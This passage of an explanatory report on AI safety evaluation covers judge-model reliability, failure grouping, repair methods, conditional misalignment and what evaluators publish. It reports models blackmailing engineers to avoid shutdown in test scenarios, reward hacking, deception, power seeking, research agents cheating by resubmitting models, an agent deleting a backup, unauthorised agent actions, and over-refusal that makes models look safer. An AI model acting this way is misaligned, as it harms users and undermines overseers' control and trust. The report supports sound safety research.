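Beesetty then asked native speakers of all 11 languages to check 179 answers. He measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

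| Comparison | Question | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers and judge model | Is the answer correct? | 0.932 |
| Native speakers and judge model | Is the failure a Collapse? | 0.093 |
| First and second native speakers | Is the failure a Collapse? | 0.659 |
| Second native speakers and the same judge model, given the human instructions | Is the failure a Collapse? | 0.636 |

Collapse is specific enough to measure, despite the first two results. The second group of speakers, who had all read the same short definition and example, largely agreed with each other, excluding 21 answers they marked as unclear. The judge model's original prompt defined Collapse more broadly and told the model to look for evidence of every type. When given the human instructions, the same model labelled failures much as people did.

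The remaining disagreement led Beesetty to find a defect in the test. In one problem, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the task is to work out what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The answer key still had 89%, but the correct answer to the translated question was 11%. All 12 models scored zero on that part of the test in both languages. In 32 sampled answers to the faulty translations, the judge model recorded 27 Collapses, while the two groups of native speakers recorded four and eight.

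An automated check that compared the numbers in each translation missed the defect, because all the numbers were right. Over the whole sample, the judge model recorded Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of speakers did. Without the part of the test that contained these translations, the ratio was 1.17.

The study covers only school maths and a single set of categories, and Beesetty checked one of the languages himself. Its practical advice should still apply to safety tests. Developers can count how many failures fit several labels and try the labels in a different order before they rank the groups by size.

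### Groups that arise by chance

Even with a perfect judge and clear labels, some groups will look weak by chance. Suppose a system fails on 4% of prompts of every kind, so it has no weak groups, and a developer sorts 2,000 prompts into 100 groups of 20. By the same calculation as for the false-claim prompts, the chance that a particular group contains four or more failures, a rate of 20% or more and at least five times the average, is 0.74%. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups does is 1 − (1 − 0.0074)¹⁰⁰, or about 52%. A language model asked what the failures in such a group have in common would probably suggest an explanation, even though they ended up together by chance.

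A stricter cut-off admits fewer false groups. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups will have five or more failures is 9%, and the chance that at least one will have six or more is 1%. But a strict cut-off discards real groups that are only moderately weak, and many methods consider far more than 100 groups.

Testing on new cases is a better check. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat a description drawn from a few errors as a hypothesis and test it on other cases that fit. In their example, a developer notices that a filter for abusive comments has flagged several harmless ones about Muslims. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to find texts that fit the description, including comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, and returns both passes and failures.

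Suppose the developer collects 50 new cases for the group that had four failures in 20, and keeps the group only if at least six of them fail. If the true failure rate is 4%, the developer has about a 1.4% chance of keeping the group. If it is 20%, the chance is about 95%. The original four failures shouldn't count towards the six, because they are the reason the developer chose the group.

### Checking a repair list

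Testing a failure group on new cases helps rule out chance, but it doesn't correct for a biased judge. A judge that mistakes quoting an insult for endorsing it will also flag new cases that contain quotations, so the group will seem confirmed. Someone therefore has to read at least some of the cases to check the judge's decisions.

Reading every flagged output by hand is manageable when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 outputs, one person could read all 145 flagged cases in a few days and remove most of the 100 false alarms. Finding the five failures that the judge missed is much harder because they are among more than 9,800 passes. Someone who read 300 of those passes at random would have an 86% chance of finding none of the five. It makes more sense to read passes from the situations where a miss would do the most harm.

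A second judge can shorten the list first. If it has the same error rates as the first judge but makes its mistakes independently, about 98% of the cases both flag will be real failures, but those cases will include only 81% of all failures. If it repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, the share of flagged cases that are real failures drops to 45%.

Judge models probably don't make mistakes independently of each other. In Beesetty's study, a second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the first about Collapse more than with the native speakers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. Two judges could therefore miss the same bad medical answer.

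*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows that an LLM judge can score well on standard measures of agreement with people and still lead evaluators to see nonexistent differences between systems. It recommends always correcting the judge's scores with a sample that people have labelled.

These problems are not a reason to choose repairs by pass rate instead, because a pass rate contains the same mistaken verdicts. Groups are still useful as hypotheses, and a developer can test a group's description before spending months on a repair. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people who saw groups from *Domino* were right about twice as often as people who saw random errors. In the invented evaluation, the false-claim group had ten failures in 20 prompts, far too many to be explained by chance. The developer should still read those ten outputs and try some new false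 claims.

A confirmed failure can be worth fixing even if it doesn't belong to a group. Yang, Hong and colleagues write that in machine learning "a single model mistake is not considered a bug", because developers care about accuracy over many inputs. That makes sense when a filter misreads one comment, but not when an agent deletes a company's backup. The developer can confirm the deletion by checking the file server for the backup, without relying on a judge.

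## Whether repairing the located failures removes their cause

Once a developer has confirmed a failure group, a common repair is to train the model on corrected versions of the failing cases. The group's failure rate then usually falls, either because the training removed the fault or because the model only learned how to behave in situations that resemble the training cases. The main reason to repair by group is that one repair is supposed to also stop failures that no test has triggered, and this depends on removing the fault.

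### Training on near-copies of the test

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix this. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test, in which the model always turned down the unethical option. The average failure rate on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

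Training on a very different dataset of 3 million tokens then worked as well as training on those 85 million. In this dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model only has to give it. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer, but they think it sensible for a narrow problem such as one specific jailbreak. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

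The team also looked for the cause of the failures. The evidence pointed to a gap in the safety training, rather than to some part of the training having accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no tools for the model to misuse. Adding tool descriptions to that training substantially reduced the failures, even though the tools did not help with the users' requests. This is a company's account of its own models, but the team changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it, which is the kind of evidence a developer needs before claiming to have repaired a cause.

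### Expanding one failing case

Few developers can search a whole training pipeline for gaps each time a test fails. A3, an open-source repair agent described by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), tries to produce a general repair from a single failing case in five main steps.

1. A language model describes the failing case and forms a hypothesis about what kind of query triggers the failure.
2. It proposes more hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. If the failing case is a user who disputes a correct date, for example, a new hypothesis might add that the user claims to be a historian.
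3. For each hypothesis, A3 uses Bloom, the scenario-writing tool described earlier, to write 20 harmful queries, and it also creates 20 harmless counterparts. The model's results on these queries guide the next hypotheses.
4. A3 uses most of the hypotheses for training and keeps about a tenth, chosen to differ from the rest, for a held-out test.
5. A second agent trains the model again and again, changing the settings and the mix of harmful, harmless and ordinary training data in response to each result.

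The harmless counterparts matter because a model can avoid one mistake by making the opposite one. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the harmful conversations that test for it, the user rejects a correct answer, while in the harmless ones the user rightly objects to the assistant's first answer. A model that learned never to back down would fail all of the harmless conversations.

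Zhang and colleagues aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than one percentage point on general benchmarks, and as few false alarms as possible. The repaired Qwen 2.5 7B failed 5.3% of the time on the held-out sycophancy hypotheses, just above the target, with 1.1% false alarms. Its failure rate on an external sycophancy benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. A similar repair for political bias raised the model's score on an external neutrality benchmark from 46% to 70%.

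The repair therefore worked on cases that A3 had not written, but much less completely. The external benchmark may be harder, but A3's held-out test is probably also too easy, because the same program wrote the training and test cases and the same model judged them. A developer who saw only the 5.3% might think the fault was nearly gone, when the model still failed two in five of the external benchmark's tests.

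Choosing training data by the name of a failure is also an unreliable way to repair it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on an older published set of sycophancy examples, it became more sycophantic on A3's tests and did worse on the external benchmark. They had tuned the training settings for A3's data, which may explain part of this result.

For one family of jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues also generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, and trained the model on corrected answers. The repaired model still failed on 12.7% of the held-out test prompts and 19% of new prompts from the training hypotheses. The researchers think A3 does better because it adapts its hypotheses to earlier results and keeps adjusting the training mix. The comparison can't show how much each contributes, but it suggests that a developer who repairs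 only the worst cases can miss many related failures. This fits EvalTree's finding that training data aimed at weak skills works better than general data.

On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the sycophancy repair cut failures by only about two percentage points and false alarms by about six. The settings that suited Qwen had lowered Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, the exam-style benchmark, from 46% to 12%, so the agent gave 85% of the training budget to ordinary data and 15% to the repair. Even a good description of a failure group may not lead to a good repair if the model loses too much of its general ability.

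### Repair from scores alone

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an experiment that seems to challenge the view that developers need failing cases. Five automated researchers, which are agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each type of failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They never saw a test example and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

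The table lists the ten failures and, for each, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the best method closed.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success and ignores what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
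| Jailbreaks | Grants a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
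| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures are geometric means. For each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

so a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 closes 0.8 of the gap. The geometric mean multiplies the shares for all n benchmarks and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of three gaps, the ordinary average is 0.53, but the geometric mean is 0. A method that closes half of each gap scores 0.5 either way. An agent working for the ordinary average would choose the first method, which leaves one benchmark exactly where it was, and an agent working for the geometric mean would choose the second.

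In the sycophancy runs, when Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to imitating public examples, the best method closed 41% of the gap on a test of biased feedback but only 1.5% on a test of social sycophancy. Without the restriction, the agents closed 68% and 33%. An arithmetic mean would have made the restricted method look reasonably successful. The geometric mean stayed low until the agents found a kind of training that improved results on both tests, which suggests that no single easy fix works for everything people call sycophancy.

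The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The selected methods made the models safer in Petri's simulated conversations for almost every failure, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

These gains depended on having several benchmarks. A team that optimised one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it, but its method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 12%. Three more teams each optimised a different test of refusing harmful requests. All three improved their score on that test, but the average change on the tests they hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. If those teams had published only the scores they had optimised, their repairs would have looked excellent.

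### What the scores already contained

The automated researchers' results show that a developer can repair a failure without reading the failing test cases. But people had already done most of the work of locating the failure. They had defined the behaviour, found several ways to measure it and inspected samples from each benchmark. They also gave the automated researchers separate results for each benchmark, with a hint about how to improve each result.

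The agents also used examples. They could write their own prompts, and 74% of their methods trained the model on its own outputs. More than half used matched pairs, such as the same scenario with and without pressure from the user, which resemble A3's harmful and harmless counterparts. Both experiments seem to have relied on contrasts to teach a model when to change its behaviour and when not to.

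An overall pass rate doesn't include this information. An agent told to improve the hypothetical 96% pass rate could fix the medical omissions and leave the backup deletion alone. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as the first obstacle to their approach, because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. A3 could at least start from the deleted backup, although its published tests cover conversations, not agents with tools.

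The gains may also be overstated, because the table gives the best of about 150 methods for most failures, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. A monitor caught 39 attempts by the agents to cheat, and 26 of these involved resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

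The Petri audit is a cleaner test because nobody used it to choose between the methods. On deception, where a higher score is worse, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so the winner's further gain in benchmark scores brought no visible improvement in the audit. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, although its benchmark score had improved.

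Most of the experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial systems. In one larger test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent in that test optimised directly for the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### Measuring what triggers a failure

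Neither experiment measured how much each feature of a prompt contributes to a failure. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) offers a way to measure this, but it was tested on reasoning problems, not on safety. A language model groups similar problems, compares wrong solutions with correct ones, and proposes failure modes, conditions that make a wrong answer more likely. The method then adds these conditions to problems the model solved and removes them from problems it failed, recalculating the correct answer if the change affects it.

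Several conditions can act together, so Yang divides the effect between them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. With K conditions, the contribution of condition i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other conditions, where |S| is the number of conditions in S and v(S) is the failure rate when they are present. Yang uses the rate of correct answers instead, which only reverses the sign. The formula averages the effect of adding condition i over every order in which the conditions could be added.

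Suppose the invented assistant agrees with 10% of false claims when the user sounds unsure and mentions no relevant job. It agrees with 50% when the user only mentions a relevant job, 20% when the user only sounds certain, and 80% when the user does both. Mentioning a job adds 40 points if the user sounds unsure and 60 if the user sounds certain, so its Shapley value is the average of these, 50 points. Sounding certain adds 10 points without a job and 30 with one, for a value of 20. The two values add up to the full 70-point rise from 10% to 80%, and the developer should probably start with the larger effect, that of mentioning a job.

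Real rankings may be less reliable. Yang repeated the analysis on samples of 40 problems from each of six groups. The average overlap between the sets of conditions was between 59% and 89%, but the rankings agreed on only about 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The set of conditions is therefore more stable than their ranking, which a developer would use to choose the first repair. The method also tests every combination of conditions, so five conditions need 32 combinations and ten would need 1,024.

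Yang did not repair any models, and knowing what triggers a failure doesn't show what fault in the model causes it. Removing the user's job from a test prompt may stop the failure, but the developer can't remove it from real conversations. The developer still has to train the model to treat experts' false claims like anybody else's and then check whether the training worked.

### What a repair can damage

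Refusing more requests is often the easiest way to make a model look safer. In one of their largest runs, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of failure at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers set a limit on refusals of harmless requests, and 69 of the 73 methods they rejected broke it. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Without the limit, they would have picked one that scored 48.0 but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

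Lost ability can be harder to detect. For each of the ten failures in the table, the winning method lowered the small model's score for following precise instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. All ten results passed the capability check because, with 200 test prompts, a method failed only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss, and Anthropic adds that the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured.

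A3's results have a similar weakness. Qwen's MMLU-Pro score fell by half a point after the sycophancy repair, within the one-point limit, but the published margin of error on each score is 2.5 points. If the original and repaired models were graded differently on 10% of questions, ruling out a one-point loss with 95% confidence would take about 2,700 questions, even if their scores were equal.

Repairs can also create or strengthen other failures, much as Adams noted that software fixes can contain errors of their own. In experiments reported in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a method for training models to behave more consistently reduced reward hacking in models that the researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, but increased sycophancy. One plausible explanation is that a model that always flatters its users is already consistent, so the training reinforces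 the habit. The paper recommends fixing sycophancy first and repeating red teaming after the training.

Such trade-offs aren't inevitable. In the week-long run, resistance to harmful requests was the area that most often got worse, declining in 135 of the 340 methods tested, but only two methods caused a statistically significant drop in any of the ten areas. Those agents were trying to improve all ten areas at once, a protection that a developer who watches only one failure doesn't have.

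### Failures that survive behind a cue

A repaired failure may also persist in situations that resemble the training that caused it. Earlier research found that models trained to write insecure code could start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The repaired models behaved well on the usual questions, but the misbehaviour could return when the instructions asked for answers in the form of computer code, even on questions that had nothing to do with programming.

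A related experiment mixed the insecure code with harmless chat from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time when it had to answer in a code format. On some questions, adding more insecure code lowered the failure rate at certain points, even though the average across questions kept rising.

Dubiński and colleagues knew which cue to try because they had created the fault. A developer who doesn't know where a failure came from has to guess the cue, and the features of the original failing cases are a sensible place to start. The repairs made misbehaviour less common even when the cue was present, but the standard test would have shown almost none of the misbehaviour that remained.

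### Testing a repair before and after

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant trains it to challenge false claims. A sound test of that repair would include the following steps.

1. Before training, set aside whole kinds of false claim, such as those about medicines, because a random selection would closely resemble the training cases. Add some cases that somebody else wrote.
2. Write a counterpart for each case in which the user is right.
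3. Decide what failure rate would count as success and how much damage elsewhere would be acceptable.
4. Give the old and new assistants the same prompts, with several outputs for each. Have people check some of the judge's verdicts on both.
5. If there are several candidate repairs, choose between them on one set of cases and test the winner once on another.
6. Repeat the tests for general ability and for earlier failures, including prompts that share features with the original failing cases. Run them again after any later training, which could undo the repair.

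Suppose the old assistant agrees with 50 of 100 held-out false claims and the new one agrees with five. The repair clearly works beyond its training cases. But suppose the new assistant also wrongly contradicts eight of 100 users who are right, while the old one contradicted only one. If the repair had made no difference to this error rate, chance would produce a rise that large only about 2% of the time.

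Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users state false claims and how often they state true ones. If users state a false claim in 20% of conversations, the repair reduces those failures from ten to one per 100 conversations. If they state a true claim that the assistant might dispute in another 60%, unjustified contradictions rise from 0.6 to 4.8 per 100. The total still falls from 10.6 to 5.8, but the added contradictions cancel nearly half of the repair's benefit. The developer might do better to add more training cases in which the user is right, and then retest on fresh prompts.

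The deleted backup needs a different test because the quickest repair doesn't remove the cause. A permission rule that blocks unconfirmed deletions works regardless of why the agent deleted the file. But the agent may still tend to free up disk space even when that means losing important data, so the developer should check whether it can overwrite the backup or move it somewhere it will be lost.

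## What to publish: totals, breakdowns or individual cases

A developer checking a repair can read every failing case in its own log. Regulators, outside researchers and deployers (the companies that build products on a model) see only what the developer or evaluator publishes, which is often little more than a total. With only a pass rate, they can't check a claimed repair or point out a serious failure that the developer missed.

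### What researchers can do with item-level data

Item-level data are the results for each test case, ideally with the prompt, the output and the test settings. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to release them wherever possible, along with any labels that describe the cases. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Anyone who wants to examine the individual results behind the other papers' scores has to pay to rerun the evaluation.

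One AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed some cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that saw only the overall accuracy might replace its radiologists with the system, but if it saw the individual cases, it would probably use both. Another system was excellent at telling pictures of ships from pictures of horses, but its accuracy score didn't show that it relied on backgrounds and on watermarks that named the source of the image.

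Jiang, Zhang and colleagues go further in their position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which argues that item-level release in a common format should be the default. They have built an archive, OpenEval, with 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items. They use it to calculate each item's discrimination, the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. A value near or below zero suggests that the item is ambiguous, has the wrong answer in the key, or tests something else. Among 567 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, one had a discrimination of 0.84, but on others some of the strongest models did worse than weaker ones.

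Jiang and colleagues took a test of simple deduction and grouped its questions by which models tended to get them right. In a typical question, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and has to say what Emily is afraid of. The groups closely matched the animal in the answer, which shouldn't matter if the test measured only deduction. Of the 332 questions with the answer "wolf", 326 fell into one group, which contained only three other questions. The models seem to have differed partly in which animals they tended to name. A developer who responded to a low total by adding deduction problems to the training data might have been fixing the wrong weakness.

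These are capability tests. On a safety test, discrimination misses any item that every model fails, as does the item response method described earlier.

Item-level data also help in checking repairs. Suppose the invented assistant fails 40 of 1,000 prompts before a repair and 30 of the same prompts after it, so its pass rate rises from 96% to 97%. The results for each prompt might show that 10 failures disappeared and no new ones arose, or that 35 disappeared and 25 arose. If the repair had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. Chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about 25% of the time. The first result is therefore good evidence of a small improvement, while the second is weak evidence of any improvement. In the second case, somebody should also read the 25 new failures.

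### Reasons to hold cases back

The main argument for publishing less is that published tests stop working. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the international network of measurement bodies called AAIMES or NAAIMES, warns that public test sets can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then no longer predict how they will do in new situations. Evaluators can plant distinctive strings of text in a test set to help detect such leaks. But the network thinks it is difficult to keep anything public out of training data, and expects the risk to fall substantially only if evaluators withhold a large proportion of each test set.

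A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how this can happen. The training data had included both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but Anthropic had first stated that it used only the training set. In one of the card's figures, Anthropic replaced scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

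Jiang and colleagues reply that openness can also reduce contamination, because developers can remove known test items from their training data and outsiders can search the published responses for signs of a leak. That seems right for careful, honest developers, but the ARC case suggests that a company can make mistakes about its own training data. The corrected figure is meaningful because it uses puzzles the company had not trained on. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Jiang and colleagues accept held-out items, access for verified researchers, and release after a fixed delay.

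Some cases are also dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model will help with a chemical weapon may contain correct answers, and readers could use a log of successful jailbreaks to repeat them. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to describe how they built and checked such datasets and perhaps to publish harmless synthetic examples. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to see some of the failures they most need to check.

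Burnell and colleagues accept privacy as another reason to withhold results. Privacy matters most for tests built from real conversations, which tend to be the most realistic. But they point out that medicine and psychology have managed to share more data despite serious privacy problems.

A developer might also patch the published cases without fixing the fault behind them. The AAIMES Network warns that developers can use a released test set to generate similar synthetic data and train on that. A filter for exact copies of test items would miss it. Anthropic's experiments with near-copies of its blackmail test, described in the previous section, suggest how misleading the resulting scores could be. Keeping the cases from the public doesn't solve this problem, because a developer can overfit to its own private log just as easily. Somebody has to keep some cases from the developer too, and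 the network considers impartial third parties suitable for this.

Finally, few people have time to read thousands of transcripts. AISI's hacking study produced 6,390, and if they averaged 5,000 words, one person would need more than 2,000 hours to read them all. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that totals let people compare systems "at a glance" and that detailed results take up more space. These are good reasons to publish a summary, but the detailed results are still worth publishing with it, because researchers can search a large file without reading all of it and everyone else can ignore it.

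Preparing the data also takes work. Jiang and colleagues note that the responses already exist after an evaluation, so nobody has to rerun the models, but someone still has to convert, check and upload the files. Maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort from many groups. Researchers may also be reluctant for less respectable reasons. According to Burnell and colleagues, many fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish further results before they do.

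### The weights inside a total

Publishing only a total still means choosing which failures matter most. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that any total combining different kinds of error depends on the weight given to each kind and on an assumed share of unsafe items.

His main example is refusal. A model can answer a harmful request (under-refusal) or refuse a harmless one (over-refusal). Let u be the share of harmful requests that it answers, o the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and π the share of test prompts that are harmful. If each error counts equally, the total failure rate is

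πu + (1 − π)o

Suppose a cautious model has u = 2% and o = 20%, while a permissive one has u = 15% and o = 2%. These are their total failure rates on three tests with different mixes of prompts.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 19.8% | 2.1% |

The cautious model looks better on the first test and much worse on the other two, although neither model has changed. Their ranking reverses when about 58% of the prompts are harmful.

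The errors probably aren't equally bad, so a deployer would also want to weight them. If 1% of its users' requests are harmful, the cautious model is better only if answering one harmful request does more than 137 times as much damage as refusing one harmless request. A deployer can work this out for its own users from u and o, but not from the total alone. Reynolds therefore recommends reporting the two errors separately. He would let a decision maker propose weights for a particular use, but wants them justified for that use.

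The same problem arises in totals that cover many subjects. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, averages scores across the tasks. Burnell and colleagues note that a simple average gives a task about sports as much influence as one about cause and effect.

Reynolds also warns that an average can hide large declines on some items because improvements on others cancel them out. He recommends publishing the changes on individual items along with a summary of the worst-affected cases. His benchmark has only 18 items, so it can't show how much this matters in practice, but the argument about weights is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the benchmark.

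Even publishing a verdict for every case may not be enough, as one output from his pilot shows. A model refused to disclose a dummy secret but repeated the secret while explaining its refusal. That output passes if the test is about refusing and fails if the test is about confidentiality. An outsider who saw only "pass" or "fail" would not know which of the two the judge had graded.

### Between a total and a full log

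Evaluators can publish much more than a total without releasing everything. The simplest addition is the pass rate and number of cases for each category. In the invented evaluation, this breakdown would show that the assistant fails on half of the false claims.

A worst-group score uses the pass rate of the lowest category as the headline result. This discourages a developer from improving the average while neglecting one group, but very small categories can distort the score. In the invented evaluation, the agent task has a pass rate of 0% from a single attempt. If the evaluator requires at least 20 prompts per category, the false claims become the worst group, and the headline result no longer reflects the deleted backup.

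Publishing counts by severity would make the backup case visible again. Readers would still rely on the developer's judgement of what is severe, and they would need a published scale that defines each level. The review of 210 safety benchmarks found that few distinguish levels of severity.

Sample transcripts let readers check those judgements, but if the developer picks them by hand, readers can't tell whether they are typical. Ten transcripts drawn at random from the 40 failures in the invented example would include the deletion only 25% of the time, so a developer could publish every case at the highest severity level and a random sample of the rest.

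When the prompts are dangerous or need to stay secret, an evaluator could give each one an anonymous number and publish its category and severity, along with the verdict for every version of the model. Outsiders could then see whether a net gain of ten passes came from fixing ten failures or from fixing 35 and causing 25 new ones. They couldn't regroup the prompts by content or check the judge's verdicts without the text, which evaluators could restrict to auditors. The public would then have to trust the auditors.

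### Two proposals for better reporting

The AAIMES Network builds its guidance around this kind of restricted access, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results without getting help to misuse the model. Governments and independent oversight bodies can receive more sensitive details under controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so they can fix them.

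For every evaluation, the network asks for the purpose and intended context of use, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks evaluators to disclose how far people checked automated verdicts. In its example of uncertainty, a model passes 83 of 100 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that passes 87 may not be better. The network's default is to be as open as possible, but it says that how much test data to withhold is an open question.

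*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making published scores traceable. It replaces the usual combination of model, benchmark and score with a path through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark itself, a subset of it, and the scoring rule. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by one index. The project's website displays the same evidence differently for researchers and policy readers, which is a sensible response to the worry about overwhelming people.

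They also used the system to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, all the results came from a single party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

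These figures suggest that many readers can't yet interpret the totals they have, let alone use them to choose what to fix. Missing settings matter especially in safety tests because temperature and the number of outputs can change whether a failure appears. But even a fully documented total doesn't identify the failing cases. The path in *Evaluation Cards* ends at a subset and a scoring rule, so a reader who wants to know what went wrong must also read the responses.

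### What recent system cards report

When an AI company releases a model, it describes the model's safety tests in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains many breakdowns. One evaluation places models in simulated workplaces, with email, browsers and sales software, and counts the tasks that end in an unintended outcome. The last column shows results with an added policy, on by default for users, that tells the model when to ask for approval.

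| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 19.7% | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5% | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 15.4% | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 15.6% | 12.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
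| Destructive actions | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The full table is far more useful than the first row alone. Sol is slightly safer than Luna by overall rate but less safe by worst category, because it makes more unauthorised transactions. The approval policy reduces Astra's unauthorised transactions but doesn't seem to help with leaked data, so a developer might look for a separate fix for the leaks. The table doesn't give the number of runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. A rate of 0.0% for destructive actions is reassuring after 10,000 opportunities but much less so after 100.

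OpenAI uses other forms of reporting elsewhere in the card. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for Astra than for Sol. This shows progress, but a regulator deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable would need the number of flags. OpenAI uses at-least-one-failure scoring for one set of jailbreaks, giving the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. It also includes excerpts from the model's reasoning to illustrate what it counts as gaming oversight. It warns repeatedly that it chose many test cases for their difficulty, so the error rates don't estimate how often users will encounter a failure.

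The card has less information about what happened to individual failures. In the sections on safe completions and simulated workplaces, OpenAI explains what counts as a failure but doesn't mention anyone reading the failing outputs. It comes closest to following individual cases in a test built from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and, separately, whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI also retests jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Both practices follow known cases from one model to the next, but OpenAI publishes only the combined results.

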